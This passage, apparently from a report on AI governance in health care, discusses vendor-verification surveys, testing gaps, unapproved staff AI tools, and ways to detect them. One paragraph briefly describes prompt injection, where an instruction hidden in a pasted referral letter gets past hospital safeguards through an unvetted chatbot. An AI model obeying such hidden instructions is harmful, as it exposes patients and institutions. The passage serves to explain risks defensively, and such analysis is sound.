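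The people who write such guidance also have interests. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026) puts membership of the council's cybersecurity group at almost 500 organisations, including insurers and technology companies. One of the leaders of both guides works for Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals. Such a broad membership probably keeps any one company from shaping the guidance to suit itself, but members might find it harder to agree on a form that asked which of them profit from a wrong output.

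Models that hospitals build for themselves are another gap, because the council's vendor guide leaves them to a separate framework. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports Scott Gottlieb's proposal that Congress write specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues against both treating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. An institution that builds its own model has all the knowledge that a vendor and a customer would otherwise have to exchange, but it has no second party to ask it difficult questions.

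### What institutions do in practice

Few institutions seem able to check what vendors tell them. *報告揭醫療業 AI 資安缺口* (林, 2026) reports that only 14.3% of the 105 health care organisations in a 2026 survey by the security company Clearwater said they could fully verify the controls in vendors' AI. Almost half could not enforce their own AI policies by technical means, and only about 40% could control what data went into AI tools. Respondents worried more about AI that came in through other companies (46%) than about attacks that use AI (34.6%).

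Clearwater sells security services, so it benefits when hospitals feel unprepared. The sample is also small. The 14.3% is about 15 organisations, and even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 22%. It was probably not random, because Clearwater's online questionnaire was open to anyone working in fields from cybersecurity to clinical informatics. People who already worry about AI security may have been more likely to answer. But respondents were judging their own organisations, and some may have overstated what they can "fully" verify.

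Other surveys also suggest that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are checking it. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, describes research in which 93% of health systems had deployed AI but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it. A hospital with nowhere to run tests gains little from a contractual right to test each update before it goes live. Geller (2026), in *Healthcare firms fail to monitor AI tools*, reports that security teams lack the capacity to monitor all the new technology.

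Insurers do not appear to be ahead. Most health plans use AI, but few have policies to govern it (Rosanes, 2026). This is worrying because device law does not cover insurers' claims models, so an insurer's own policy is one of the few safeguards.

These figures cover controls, testing and policies, and do not measure how many institutions ask who would gain from a wrong output. That share could well be smaller, since the standard forms do not include that question.

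### Tools that nobody approved

A tool cannot be assessed before launch if nobody knows it is in use. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely, partly because the surveys asked different questions.

| Survey | Finding |
|---|---|
| Clearwater, 105 health care organisations | 30.8% had found staff using unapproved AI tools |
| Imprivata, 250 security and AI officials | 72% said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval |
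| Survey of 151 health care leaders | 70% had found a tool built with AI that handled patient data without IT's knowledge |
| Index of health insurers | 60% had employees using unapproved AI tools |

*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports the Imprivata figure, and *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the survey of 151 leaders. Rosanes reports the insurers' figure. Imprivata and Clearwater both sell security products. Clearwater's low figure may not be reassuring, because an organisation that cannot monitor its AI tools will also find fewer unapproved ones.

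These tools can cause harm without an attacker. Bettelheim reports that in 2024 an automated note-taker from the company Otter joined an online meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

A chatbot that the hospital has never examined is convenient for an attacker. If a doctor pastes a referral letter into it, an instruction hidden in the letter bypasses the hospital's safeguards. Nobody has asked who pays the chatbot's maker or whether a drug company can influence its answers. If the advice is wrong, the hospital may have no record that the doctor used a chatbot.

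A ban alone is unlikely to work, because staff adopt these tools to save time and can easily hide them. If approval takes six months, many will use a free chatbot they can open in seconds. Offering an approved tool that does the same job removes much of the reason to use an unapproved one. It would also help to start with a short review and require a full threat assessment only for tools that influence care or payment.

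To find the rest, the coordinating council suggests that the hospital check network traffic for connections to known AI services and search its lists of installed software. It also warns that new firmware on a device or a new feature in a records system can add AI to products the hospital approved long ago. Comparing the hospital's equipment list with the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices will uncover some of these, but none of these checks will find a chatbot on a doctor's own phone.
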